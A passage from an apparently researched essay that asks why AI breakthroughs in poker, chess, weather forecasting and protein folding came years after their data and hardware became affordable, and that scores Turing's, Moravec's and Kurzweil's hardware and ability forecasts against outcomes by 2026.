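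The table also has no column for compute, which would probably look a lot like the column for data. Watson ran on a server model IBM had introduced the year before, and Deep Blue's chess chips were new for the 1997 match. Anything people replace often will be fairly new whenever someone checks, while an algorithm dated from its first paper keeps getting older. If a field gets a new standard dataset every five years, the current one will be two and a half years old on average, whether or not anyone was waiting for it.

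All six cases are also successes. Testing whether datasets set off breakthroughs would require listing the large datasets of the period and counting how many led to a breakthrough within, say, three years. The public archive of protein structures, which opened in 1971, would have counted as a failure for decades.

Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, if trained on the right datasets. Language models were passing many such exams by 2023, so his timing was good. But those models used the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and GPT-4 needed $800 million of hardware.

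### New data sources instead of new ideas

The AI researcher Jack Morris made a better case for datasets in 2025, in an essay reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He did not compare ages. He named four breakthroughs that led to current language models and matched each with a source of data that it was the first to use at scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, 2012 | ImageNet |
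| Transformers, 2017 | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that researchers would have found another way to use each data source. Without the transformer, for example, they might have trained LSTMs on the web. As evidence, he describes a group that spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer in hundreds of ways. It ended up performing about as well as the transformer on the same data, which suggests to him that a dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

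James Betker, who was then training generative models at OpenAI, went further in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He reported that models trained on the same data for long enough end up nearly the same, whatever their design. As Willison quotes him, this holds only for models with enough parameters and training time, so it assumes plenty of compute. Two designs that reach the same result may differ a hundredfold in the compute they need, and if the price of compute halves every two years, it takes about thirteen years to fall that far.

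Epoch AI estimated that about 45% of the progress on ImageNet came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. Over three-quarters of the gain from algorithms came from using compute more efficiently, and the rest came from using data more efficiently. This doesn't refute Morris, who is interested in what happens when a new dataset arrives. More than half of the models in the study trained on the same million or so images, so the figures describe progress after a dataset exists.

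The dates are a bigger problem for Morris's argument. Compilers have existed since the 1950s, so the data source behind reasoning models was available for about seventy years. It became useful only once models were good enough, because a checker can't help a model that never gets an answer right. Morris expects the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, perhaps video. He cites an estimate that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. But he says Google will train on it when models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough. If so, the video is available before the compute needed to train on it. His four cases are good evidence that breakthroughs need a suitable source of data, but they don't show that the data was usually the last thing to arrive.

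### Poker for $144

Some learned systems won years after their data and hardware became affordable. The cheapest was Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). It used no records of human play.

The program taught itself a basic strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation. In each round of training, it deals a hand and plays it out using every player's current strategy, which is random at first. For each of one player's decisions, it then calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

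The early totals come from nearly random play, so the program has to outgrow them. With equal weights, the first of T rounds still makes up 1/T of the total. Pluribus gave round t a weight of t during early training, which cuts the first round's share to:

**1 / (1 + 2 + … + T) = 2 / (T(T + 1))**

After 1,000 rounds, that is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000.

The designers still supplied some knowledge by limiting the program to between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and having it treat similar hands as identical. But it learned from its own play which actions to choose, so it counts as a learned method.

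Pluribus improved on its basic strategy during a game by searching ahead. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and score the position it reaches, but this fails in poker because the value of a position depends on how opponents will react to the player's whole strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as anything else against an opponent who chooses at random, until the opponent notices and switches to paper. Pluribus therefore assumed that beyond the point where its search stopped, each player could choose among four strategies: the basic one, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, this shortcut helps explain why the program needed so little computing power.

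Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at cloud rates for spare capacity. During play, the program ran on two ordinary server processors. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the paper, found them selling for $500 each.

In one test, five professionals played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Each result is about two standard errors above zero. Neither is overwhelming evidence alone, but both show Pluribus winning, and the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck.

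The match was against people, so it isn't strictly a crossover. Brown and Sandholm note that every competitive Texas hold'em program had used some version of the same method for at least six years, so learned programs had already replaced engineered ones.

A laboratory could probably have bought enough hardware in about 2012. AMD was selling 16-core server processors for around $500, so 64 cores with 512 gigabytes of memory cost roughly $10,000. Those cores were slower than the ones Pluribus used, so the date could be as late as about 2015. The method wasn't ready by then. Researchers had published the basic version of regret minimisation in 2007 and the faster version that samples hands in 2009, but the search shortcut and the new weighting came only in 2018 and 2019.

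### A small network inside a chess program

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the best chess program, in 2017, but it used thousands of TPUs to train. In August 2020, the volunteers who develop Stockfish added a neural network that runs on ordinary processors (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*).

Stockfish searches millions of positions a second and scores the ones where it stops looking. The old scoring function was a formula built from chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned. The network takes little more than the positions of the pieces as input. It was trained on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth that used the formula. Because those scores already included several moves of looking ahead, the network learned to estimate immediately what the formula needed a search to find, so it could become better than the formula.

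NNUE is an "efficiently updatable" neural network. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program adjusts the first layer's totals instead of recalculating them. This avoids most of the computation, since the first layer holds nearly all of the roughly ten million parameters. The idea came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Wikipedia's *Efficiently updatable neural network* dates it to a 2018 paper by Yu Nasu.

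*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a 130-point gain over the previous version, equivalent to scoring about 68% against it. The program still used the old formula for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than the network's extra accuracy. The project deleted the formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Lichess.

The training compute can be estimated from the network's size. Each side has at most 30 active inputs feeding 256 units, and the later layers have about 17,400 connections, so one position takes:

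**30 × 256 × 2 + 2 × 17,400 ≈ 50,000 FLOP**

If the network saw ten billion examples, for instance a billion positions ten times each, then with the usual factor of three, training takes 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, about 0.3% of AlexNet's total. One $1,000 desktop from 2002 could have done that in ten days. Scoring the billion positions would have taken longer. At a hundredth of a second each, it takes 116 days on a modern processor core, or perhaps two months on ten of the 2002 desktops. A tenfold error in the number of examples would move the date by about five years.

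So a laboratory could have trained such a network in the early 2000s, more than fifteen years before Stockfish adopted one. It is less clear whether it would have won then. Both programs in a chess match usually run on the same kind of machine, and the network slows the search because each position takes longer to score. Recent processors limit the slowdown by doing many small calculations at once. A processor from 2002 did fewer at a time, so the slower search might have cancelled out the benefit of better scores.

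### Forty years of weather on one card

Weather forecasting has had a strong engineered method for decades. National and international centres feed current observations into physics-based simulations of the atmosphere that run on supercomputers. Two of the leading systems belong to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US weather agency, whose model is called GFS.

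Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a competitor on a single graphics card. The network's input is about five million numbers, which give six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 heights on a one-degree grid. It predicts how they will change over the next six hours, then starts from that prediction to forecast the following six. Training on 36 years of past weather took five and a half days on an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, which cost about $370 to rent. The trained network produces a five-day forecast in 0.8 seconds.

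For 2020, the forecasts from Keisler's model were generally better than those of GFS and worse than ECMWF's. But the model had several advantages in the comparison. Keisler made the forecasts afterwards, and the starting data could contain information from up to twelve hours after the forecast's start time. He tried to correct for this by shifting the results six hours. The comparison also left out the tropics and used a coarse grid, while the physical models simulate details about ten times finer.

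The scoring method may also favour networks of this kind. It measures average squared error, which counts a storm forecast in slightly the wrong place as two errors, one at the forecast location and one at the actual location. A blurred forecast avoids this, and Keisler's forecasts did become smoother over time. Similarly, *WeatherBench 2* (2023) says the average of ECMWF's 50 parallel forecasts often scores very well although it isn't a realistic forecast.

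Learned models overtook ECMWF's main forecast later in 2022. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) described a Google DeepMind model that beat that forecast on about 90% of the measures compared. The model's grid was four times finer in each direction than Keisler's, and it trained on 32 TPUs for about four weeks, using 160 times as many chip-days.

The data came from ERA5, an archive that ECMWF makes by combining past observations with a weather model to fill in the gaps. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *Global reanalysis* that ECMWF released parts of it in 2017 and 2018, and the complete record from 1979 onwards in January 2019. Keisler's model came three years after that complete release. But an older archive, ERA-Interim, already covered the same years. Its grid spacing was 79 kilometres, finer than Keisler's one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator),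 and it had a record every six hours, which matches the network's time step.

ERA-Interim might therefore have been enough from about 2011, when its coverage reached back to 1979. The main argument against this is that ERA-Interim was less accurate than ERA5, so a network trained on it might not have beaten GFS. Hersbach and colleagues found that forecasts started from ERA5 stayed useful for up to about a day longer than those started from ERA-Interim.

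The hardware was affordable before ERA5 was complete. If the A100 ran at 40% of its peak speed, Keisler's training run took about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, seven times as much as AlexNet's. In 2014, four Titan Black gaming cards matched the A100's peak speed for $4,000, but had only 24 gigabytes of memory in total. By 2017, four GTX 1080 Ti cards had 44 gigabytes and more than twice the speed for $2,800. Keisler credits the A100's large memory for letting him use a bigger model and a denser grid than earlier groups. He also credits a change in how he scaled the errors during training, which took no extra hardware.

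### AlphaFold 2

Protein structure prediction had data for far longer, but the winning system needed a much larger budget. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1971, researchers have deposited measured shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures by 2020. That year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest to predict unpublished structures, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100.

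DeepMind trained the network on 128 TPU cores for about eleven days, and equated them to 100 to 200 graphics processors. At $10,000 each, the price of a V100, those processors would have cost $1 million to $2 million. Gaming cards with the same total peak speed cost $30,000 to $60,000 in 2025, so a laboratory won't afford the run until the late 2020s at the earliest. A company could have afforded it in about 2007, using several thousand of the first cards that ran CUDA.

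Wissner-Gross's method could give this dataset almost any age. The archive was 49 years old when AlphaFold 2 won, but it gets new structures every week, so by the rule he used for Watson it was new. The date it became large enough is a better measure. Experiments with OpenFold, a later open copy of the network, showed that about 10,000 protein chains were enough for most of its accuracy, and the archive passed 10,000 structures around 1999. But AlphaFold 2 also learns from the sequences of related proteins in other species, and databases of those sequences grew enormously after 2000. Any date from 1999 to 2014 is defensible, and even 2014 leaves six years in which the data existed and a company could have paid for the hardware.

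### The cost of the search

All of these dates are based on the cost of the winning run alone, as if the group already knew how to do it. The most serious objection is that a group must be able to afford the whole search for a working method. A commenter, apparently the essayist Gwern, made this argument in a LessWrong discussion of Epoch AI's study of ImageNet progress. He wrote that comparing a modern recipe with old hardware is useful for forecasting but doesn't explain what caused the progress. Better algorithms come from many experiments, which take compute, so the cost of the final run is only a lower bound on the cost of the result. He considered algorithmic progress to be just compute in another form. He pointed out that researchers had described networks with shortcut connections by 1989 but couldn't make use of them at the time.

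Others in the discussion replied that researchers mostly find improvements in small runs, and know how a method will behave before they try it at full size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt this. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time in small experiments, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Adding improvements from the wider literature brought the total to less than a hundred. Much of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the run, so a group with only small machines would have seen little reason to switch.

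A commenter in *Implementing old methods more vigorously* argues that people's time matters more than compute. On this view, researchers given the recipe for a small GPT model in 2008 could have built it in under a year. Given today's computers but no recipe, they would have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking of experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results take longer than waiting for the runs to finish.

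Very few groups have published how much compute their search used. One exception is a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues of the energy used by language research. They logged every job behind one of their own earlier models. A single training run took about 120 hours on a graphics processor. The whole project, with 4,789 jobs, took about 240,000 hours, or 2,000 times as much compute as one run. On the four graphics processors that a typical academic has, it would have taken almost seven years.

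This ratio is far above the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for large language models. The two figures are consistent if the ratio falls as runs get more expensive, because nobody can repeat a $40 million run thousands of times. The cost of the final run therefore understates the cost of the search most when the final run is very cheap, as it was for several of the late wins in this section.

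Poker fits the argument well. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess* reports that Libratus, the program Brown and Sandholm built before Pluribus, used about 15 million core-hours to develop its strategy for two-player poker. That is 1,200 times as much as Pluribus used two years later, and would have taken the Pluribus server 27 years. Brown said of Pluribus, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap."

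In weather forecasting, by contrast, Keisler's $370 run came before GraphCast. He mentions many small experiments without giving their total cost, but even a hundred of them, each at a tenth of the final run's price, would have cost $3,700, well within a laboratory budget. He also borrowed his basic design from earlier work on simulating physical systems, so others had already done part of the search for it.

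If every failed attempt by every earlier group counts, the compute used to search for a method can explain any delay, because nobody can say when the search began. To make this explanation testable, groups would need to agree in advance on what to count. The simplest measure is the total processor time of all jobs in a project, divided by the processor time of the final run. Most shared clusters already record each job's processor time, so a group would only need to label its jobs by project. Outsiders can set an upper limit on the total by multiplying the number of machines a group had by the length of the project.

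Researchers have little reason to do this. Journals don't usually ask for it, companies treat their computing use as a trade secret, and much early work happens on personal machines that nobody logs. The chess program Stockfish is unusual because it has a public record of its tests, in which volunteers' computers play thousands of games to check every proposed change. By 2018, when its scoring formula was still built by hand, the tests had used more than a thousand years of processor time. Searching for better hand-built methods takes computing too, and a comparison that counts it only for learned methods would be unfair.

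Gwern attributes late wins to a lack of conviction as well as to search cost. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he estimated that training GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, and argued that larger companies had the money and hardware but didn't believe scaling would work. He quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas had existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and then "conviction". Gwern also observes that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before", which fits poker and Go. If search costs cause the delay, the groups with the most compute should usually win first, but if a lack of conviction does, a small group that believes in the method can beat them, as Keisler did with GFS.

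### The dates

The weather dates use Keisler's run, which beat GFS but not ECMWF. The chess dates use the small network in Stockfish instead of AlphaZero.

| | Poker | Chess | Weather | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability date, $10,000 | 2012 to 2015 | early 2000s | 2014 to 2017 | late 2020s or later |
| Affordability date, $10 million | about 1997 | early 1990s | about 2001 | about 2007 |
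| Data date | none needed | none needed | 2019, or about 2011 with ERA-Interim | 1999 to 2014 |
| Crossover | 2019, against professionals | 2020 on ordinary processors, 2017 with TPUs | 2022 | 2020 |
| Lag, laboratory budget | 4 to 7 years | more than 15 years | 3 years, or 5 to 8 with ERA-Interim | a win at least 6 years early |
| Lag, company budget | about 22 years | more than 25 years | 3 years, or 11 with ERA-Interim | 6 to 13 years |

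Chess has the longest lag so far on a laboratory budget, and errors in the hardware estimate probably don't explain all of it. Even if the network needed a hundred times the compute assumed here, a laboratory could have trained it on graphics cards by the early 2010s. The poker lag is shorter, and a company with the hardware in 1997 would have had to wait ten years for the first version of the learning method. For weather, the main uncertainty is whether the older archive was good enough. Training Keisler's network on ERA-Interim could test that for a few hundred dollars.

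## How Turing's and Moravec's forecasts had turned out by 2026

Turing's fifty-year forecast period ended in 2000. Moravec's last deadline for cheap brain-scale hardware is 2030, and he expected machines to match human ability between 2028 and 2048, so part of his record is still open. Both men forecast how much computing people would be able to buy and what machines would do with it, and the table scores the two kinds of forecast separately. It also covers the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used the same kind of price trend in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

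| Forecast | Hardware | Outcome | Ability | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of storage by about 2000 | On time | Fools judges 30% of the time in a five-minute chat, by about 2000 | Met in 2023, with far more storage |
| Moravec, 1976–78 | 10^12 operations per second for $1 million by 1986 to 1988 | About 1999 | Human equivalence on that hardware | Not met |
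| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | 2003, for $5 million to $7 million | None for this date | |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | 2014 to 2017 | Human equivalence by about 2028 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for about $1,000 in the 2020s | 2018 to 2025 | Robots that do chores by 2010 and match people by 2040 | Chores missed, the rest not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^12 for $1,000 by 2009 | 2008 | Many separate predictions for 2009 | Mixed, but better than assessors expected |

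### Buying 10^13 operations per second

Turing forecast that computers would have a billion bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, by about 2000. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had 64 to 128 megabytes of working memory, so he was right almost to the year. This was his easiest forecast, because he thought a hundredth of that capacity was practicable in 1950. According to Moravec, the supercomputers of 1990 already had a billion bytes, eight times Turing's figure.

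Moravec's 1988 target of 10^13 operations per second for $10 million was met in the autumn of 2003, when Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers. Hassan Aref, the university's dean of engineering, put its speed at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s and its hardware cost at $5.2 million. In *Recipe for an Affordable Supercomputer* (2004), he wrote that the team assembled it in three months and that only two computers in the world were faster. The Vindicator's *Super bargain* (2003) put the price at about $7 million. In 2004 the university replaced the desktops with Apple servers for another $600,000 and reached 12.25 trillion FLOP/s, according to The Mac Observer's *Virginia Tech Xserve G5 Cluster Hits 12.25 Teraflops*. Adding that to Aref's figure gives $5.8 million, which may be where Moravec got the "about six million dollars" he remembered that year.

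At any of these prices, the forecast came true six years early because the builders used mass-market parts. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of the time, ran about 3.5 times as fast but cost at least $250 million.

Moravec also recalled forecasting, at the end of the 1970s, that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a supercomputer with 10^12 operations per second in about twenty years. He was right about the speed, the date and the kind of customer. ASCI Red, the first machine to pass that speed, was running by 1997 at a weapons laboratory, which used it to simulate bombs rather than for AI research.

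For the $1,000 machine, the first consumer graphics cards to reach each speed were these:

| Target | Precision | Card | Launch | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 32-bit | AMD Radeon R9 295X2 (two chips on one card) | April 2014 | $1,499 |
| 10^13, under $1,000 | 32-bit | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | $699 |
| 10^14 | 16-bit, matrix arithmetic only | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 |
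| 10^14 | 32-bit | Nvidia RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 |

Inflation roughly halved the value of the dollar between 1988 and 2014, and did the same between 1998 and 2025. The AMD card cost about $750 in 1988 dollars, which left enough of Moravec's budget for a cheap computer to put it in. The RTX 5090 cost about $1,025 in 1998 dollars, close to Moravec's figure, but that price covers only the card, and shops often charged well above it.

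Precision matters more, because the score for Virginia Tech's cluster counted 64-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do slowly. The RTX 5090 runs at about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits, so by that measure no $1,000 card has reached even 10^13. That measure seems too strict for this forecast, though. Moravec got his number from programs that detect edges in camera images, which need little precision, and neural networks run well at 16 bits or fewer.

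Moravec counted instructions, while chip makers count floating-point operations (FLOP), and there is no fixed ratio between the two. A graphics card can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, which its maker counts as two FLOP. A processor of the 1990s might have needed ten instructions to fetch the numbers, do one FLOP and store the result. One FLOP can therefore correspond to anywhere from half an instruction to about ten.

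Moravec's forecast is far from coming true if the home computer has to reach 100 million MIPS on its ordinary processor. A 16-core desktop processor from 2019 ran at about 750,000 MIPS, less than a hundredth of the target. Moravec told Dan Clemmensen in 1998 that the advantages of special chips tended not to last, but graphics cards have kept theirs for nearly twenty years. Without them, his forecast would not have come true on time.

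Moravec's rule that computers need one megabyte of memory per MIPS did not hold for graphics cards. The rule implied that matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090.

Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate". It was safe as a deadline but much too cautious about how fast prices would fall. Moravec's two dates, $10 million in 2010 and $1,000 in 2030, imply that the price halves every eighteen months. At that rate, 10^13 operations per second would have cost about $400,000 in 2017, but by then a $699 gaming card could do it. His 1998 version assumed faster progress and a target ten times higher, and its range of possible dates, 2017 to 2037, includes the actual dates.

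Other forecasters who extended the same trend did about as well on speed. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to pass 10^14 calculations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and they did so in 2005 and 2018. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10^12 in 2009, and by mid-2008 a $300 gaming card had that peak speed. But he expected $4,000 to buy 2 × 10^16, his estimate for the human brain, by 2019. That was about forty times more than the money bought, even counting 16-bit calculations and adjusting for inflation.

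### Turing's game, played since 2023

Turing expected that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have tested language models against a similar standard since 2023. In their first two studies, a judge chatted with one partner and decided whether it was a person or a machine. In the 2025 study, the judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, which is closer to Turing's three-player game.

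| Test | Best model | Judged human | ELIZA judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 22% |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | 22% |
| 2025, two partners | GPT-4.5 playing a character | 73% | 23% |
| Replication, two partners, 15 minutes | GPT-5 playing a character | 59% | 17% |

When judges talked to one partner at a time, 66% of real people passed as human in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) and 67% did in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). If half of the partners were machines, judges tested with GPT-4 were right about 58% of the time in 2023 and 57% in 2024, well below the 70% in Turing's forecast. So a program met his standard in 2023, about 23 years late. An earlier claim dates from 2014, when the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old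 Ukrainian boy had fooled 33% of its judges, but only about thirty judges took part.

The same calculation gives 72.5% for ELIZA in 2024. ELIZA mostly turns the judge's words into questions, yet it came within three points of passing, so 70% is a weak standard.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a harder test, in which a judge has to choose between a person and a machine. A perfect imitator should win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, significantly more often than its human competitors, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, won 56%. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that those experiments had 126 students and 158 paid online participants, and that a replication had another 205. The replication tripled the time to fifteen minutes, but this did not help the judges much.

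Jones and Bergen told the models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time, which still met Turing's 30% but fell well short of half. Judges mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen argues in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since models already answer many questions faster and better than people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, objects that a model should have to pass under harder conditions before anyone says it has passed. Students were slightly better than strangers at spotting the machine, possibly because they could ask about campus life, so expert judges would probably do better still.

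That objection is fair if the question is whether machines think, but Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The forecast fails on storage instead. Turing expected the winning program to run on a computer with a billion bits of storage, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, about 6,500 times as much. Nobody has shown that a program of 125 megabytes, the size Turing expected, can pass.

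In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That was wrong in 2000 and is only partly right now. Johnson describes four San Diego scholars from different fields who argue that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards, and who try to explain why that conclusion provokes such strong reactions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thinking, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they have not passed.

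### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Whether Moravec's best-known forecast has failed depends on the date it gave, and people disagree about that. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an invented conversation in which Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive around 2010. The invented Moravec reasons that the brain does 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers will match it by 2010. If that was the forecast, it failed at least a decade ago.

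Readers objected in the comments. Gwern said the 1998 paper forecast only when cheap hardware would arrive, and that research would then need more time to turn it into powerful systems. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated a failing argument between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier date came to look less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called that uncharitable. He noted that *Mind Children* gave two hardware dates, 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, and he read it as forecasting transformative AI sometime between them, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, found a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028. The section was about the computing power of a personal computer. Elsewhere Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

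Moravec's 2004 account goes against the 2010 date. He wrote that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI "seemed unlikely", and that this was why he turned to writing the book. So in 1988 he didn't expect anyone to give AI researchers the 2010 machine, and he dated human equivalence to when ordinary researchers could buy the hardware. The evidence favours 2028 for human equivalence and 2038 for machines that surpass people in everything.

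Yudkowsky has a point, though, that if computing power is what holds AI back, a $10 million computer should have produced something remarkable for anyone who tried. He also gives Moravec credit for the supercomputer date in a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which puts the actual year at 2008. That is at least five years too late, since Virginia Tech's cluster and two faster machines existed by the end of 2003.

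In the 2004 account, Moravec remembered predicting 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer "by about 2020 or 2030", but in the book he predicted that speed in a $1,000 computer by 2030. On the book's trend, the price of a given speed falls tenfold every five years, so a $10,000 machine would have arrived in about 2025, in the middle of the range he remembered. The hardware was early by either forecast. In 2008, nine $300 gaming cards together had the necessary peak speed.

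### Human equivalence, two years before the deadline

Press coverage in 2026 mostly treated Moravec as vindicated. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, presents his 1988 forecast as one that looked impossible at the time and now worries experts. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) reports an interview that year in which Moravec said that progress was broadly on track and that the rest would not take long. He admitted one serious misjudgement. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, would pass the Turing test so soon.

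Moravec set a demanding standard in 1998. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were gradually flooding, and wrote that when the flood covers the highest peaks, there will be machines that can "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". Machines were already doing impressive work on narrow subjects. Theorem proving was one of the foothills, and his example of the state of the art was EQP, which had proved a sixty-year-old conjecture in Boolean algebra in 1996. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. A machine as fast as his estimate of the brain would execute that many in a second and a half.

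But "any subject" covers far more than theorems. In one of his questions for Moravec, Gwern describes language models as good at writing, coding and reasoning but physically incompetent. Moravec's forecast looks much better now than it did in 2010, and 2028 no longer seems far wrong for work done at a keyboard. Still, calling the forecast fulfilled would be generous when machines' abilities are this uneven.

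### Robots

Moravec built robots, and most of his forecasts were about them. His book *Robot* (1998) gave four generations of general-purpose machines, each matched to an animal by computing power:

| Due | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does varied chores by following programs |
| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
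| 2030 | about 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a mental model of the world |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons |

In his article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described the first generation in more detail. He predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He added in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that useful robots would not need anything like a human-sized brain.

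Ordinary desktop computers had passed 3,000 MIPS by about 2002, eight years before Moravec expected the hardware for his first generation of robots. The robots themselves never arrived, and nobody was selling a general-purpose robot for household chores by 2010. People bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners in the 2000s, but each did only that one job. Moravec's own company, Seegrid, was building self-steering vehicles in 2004 with about a billion operations per second on board, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

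Sixteen years after that deadline, Gwern described robotics in his questions as still confined to the factory. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that technologists have been predicting a turning point since language models took off in late 2022.

Rachman and colleagues imagine general-purpose humanoids in a care home in 2036, making beds, collecting laundry and carrying cups of coffee. They say this will stay fiction unless robots become safe. Moravec expected robots to do roughly these chores by 2010, so even in this hopeful scenario they are about 25 years late.

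Moravec also got the order of the generations wrong. He put reasoning last, in 2040, after robots had mastered movement, learning and imagination. In 2026, language models reason well while robots struggle with housework. His other schedule, the flood, did better because it put theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. But it also put social interaction among the last skills machines would reach, and language models showed that skill in Jones and Bergen's game.

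Machines could hold a conversation before they could dust in large part because there was more data to learn conversation from. People had been filling the web with text for decades before anyone trained a language model on it, and nobody had kept a comparable record of hands picking things up. Moravec had hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay to gather such experience, but there were no useful robots to sell, so the industry stayed small and gathered little data. Computing prices alone would have given a forecaster in 1998 no reason to expect this order.

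### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's estimate of the brain was an estimate of what it takes to run a finished mind, and for conversation it holds up surprisingly well. LLaMa-3.1-405B does about two FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word that it writes. At five pieces a second, a brisk speaking pace, that is:

**405 × 10^9 × 2 × 5 ≈ 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s**

This is less than half of Moravec's 1988 figure and a twenty-fifth of his 1998 one. A single RTX 5090 is more than fast enough but has too little memory, since the parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits and would fill about 25 such cards.

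Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, on up to 16,000 H100 chips worth about $450 million at the 2024 price. Virginia Tech's cluster, which matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, would have needed about 120,000 years to do the same training. If the cost of running a mind had decided the date, a machine could have passed Turing's test in about 2003. A machine passed it twenty years later, when companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware to train a single model.

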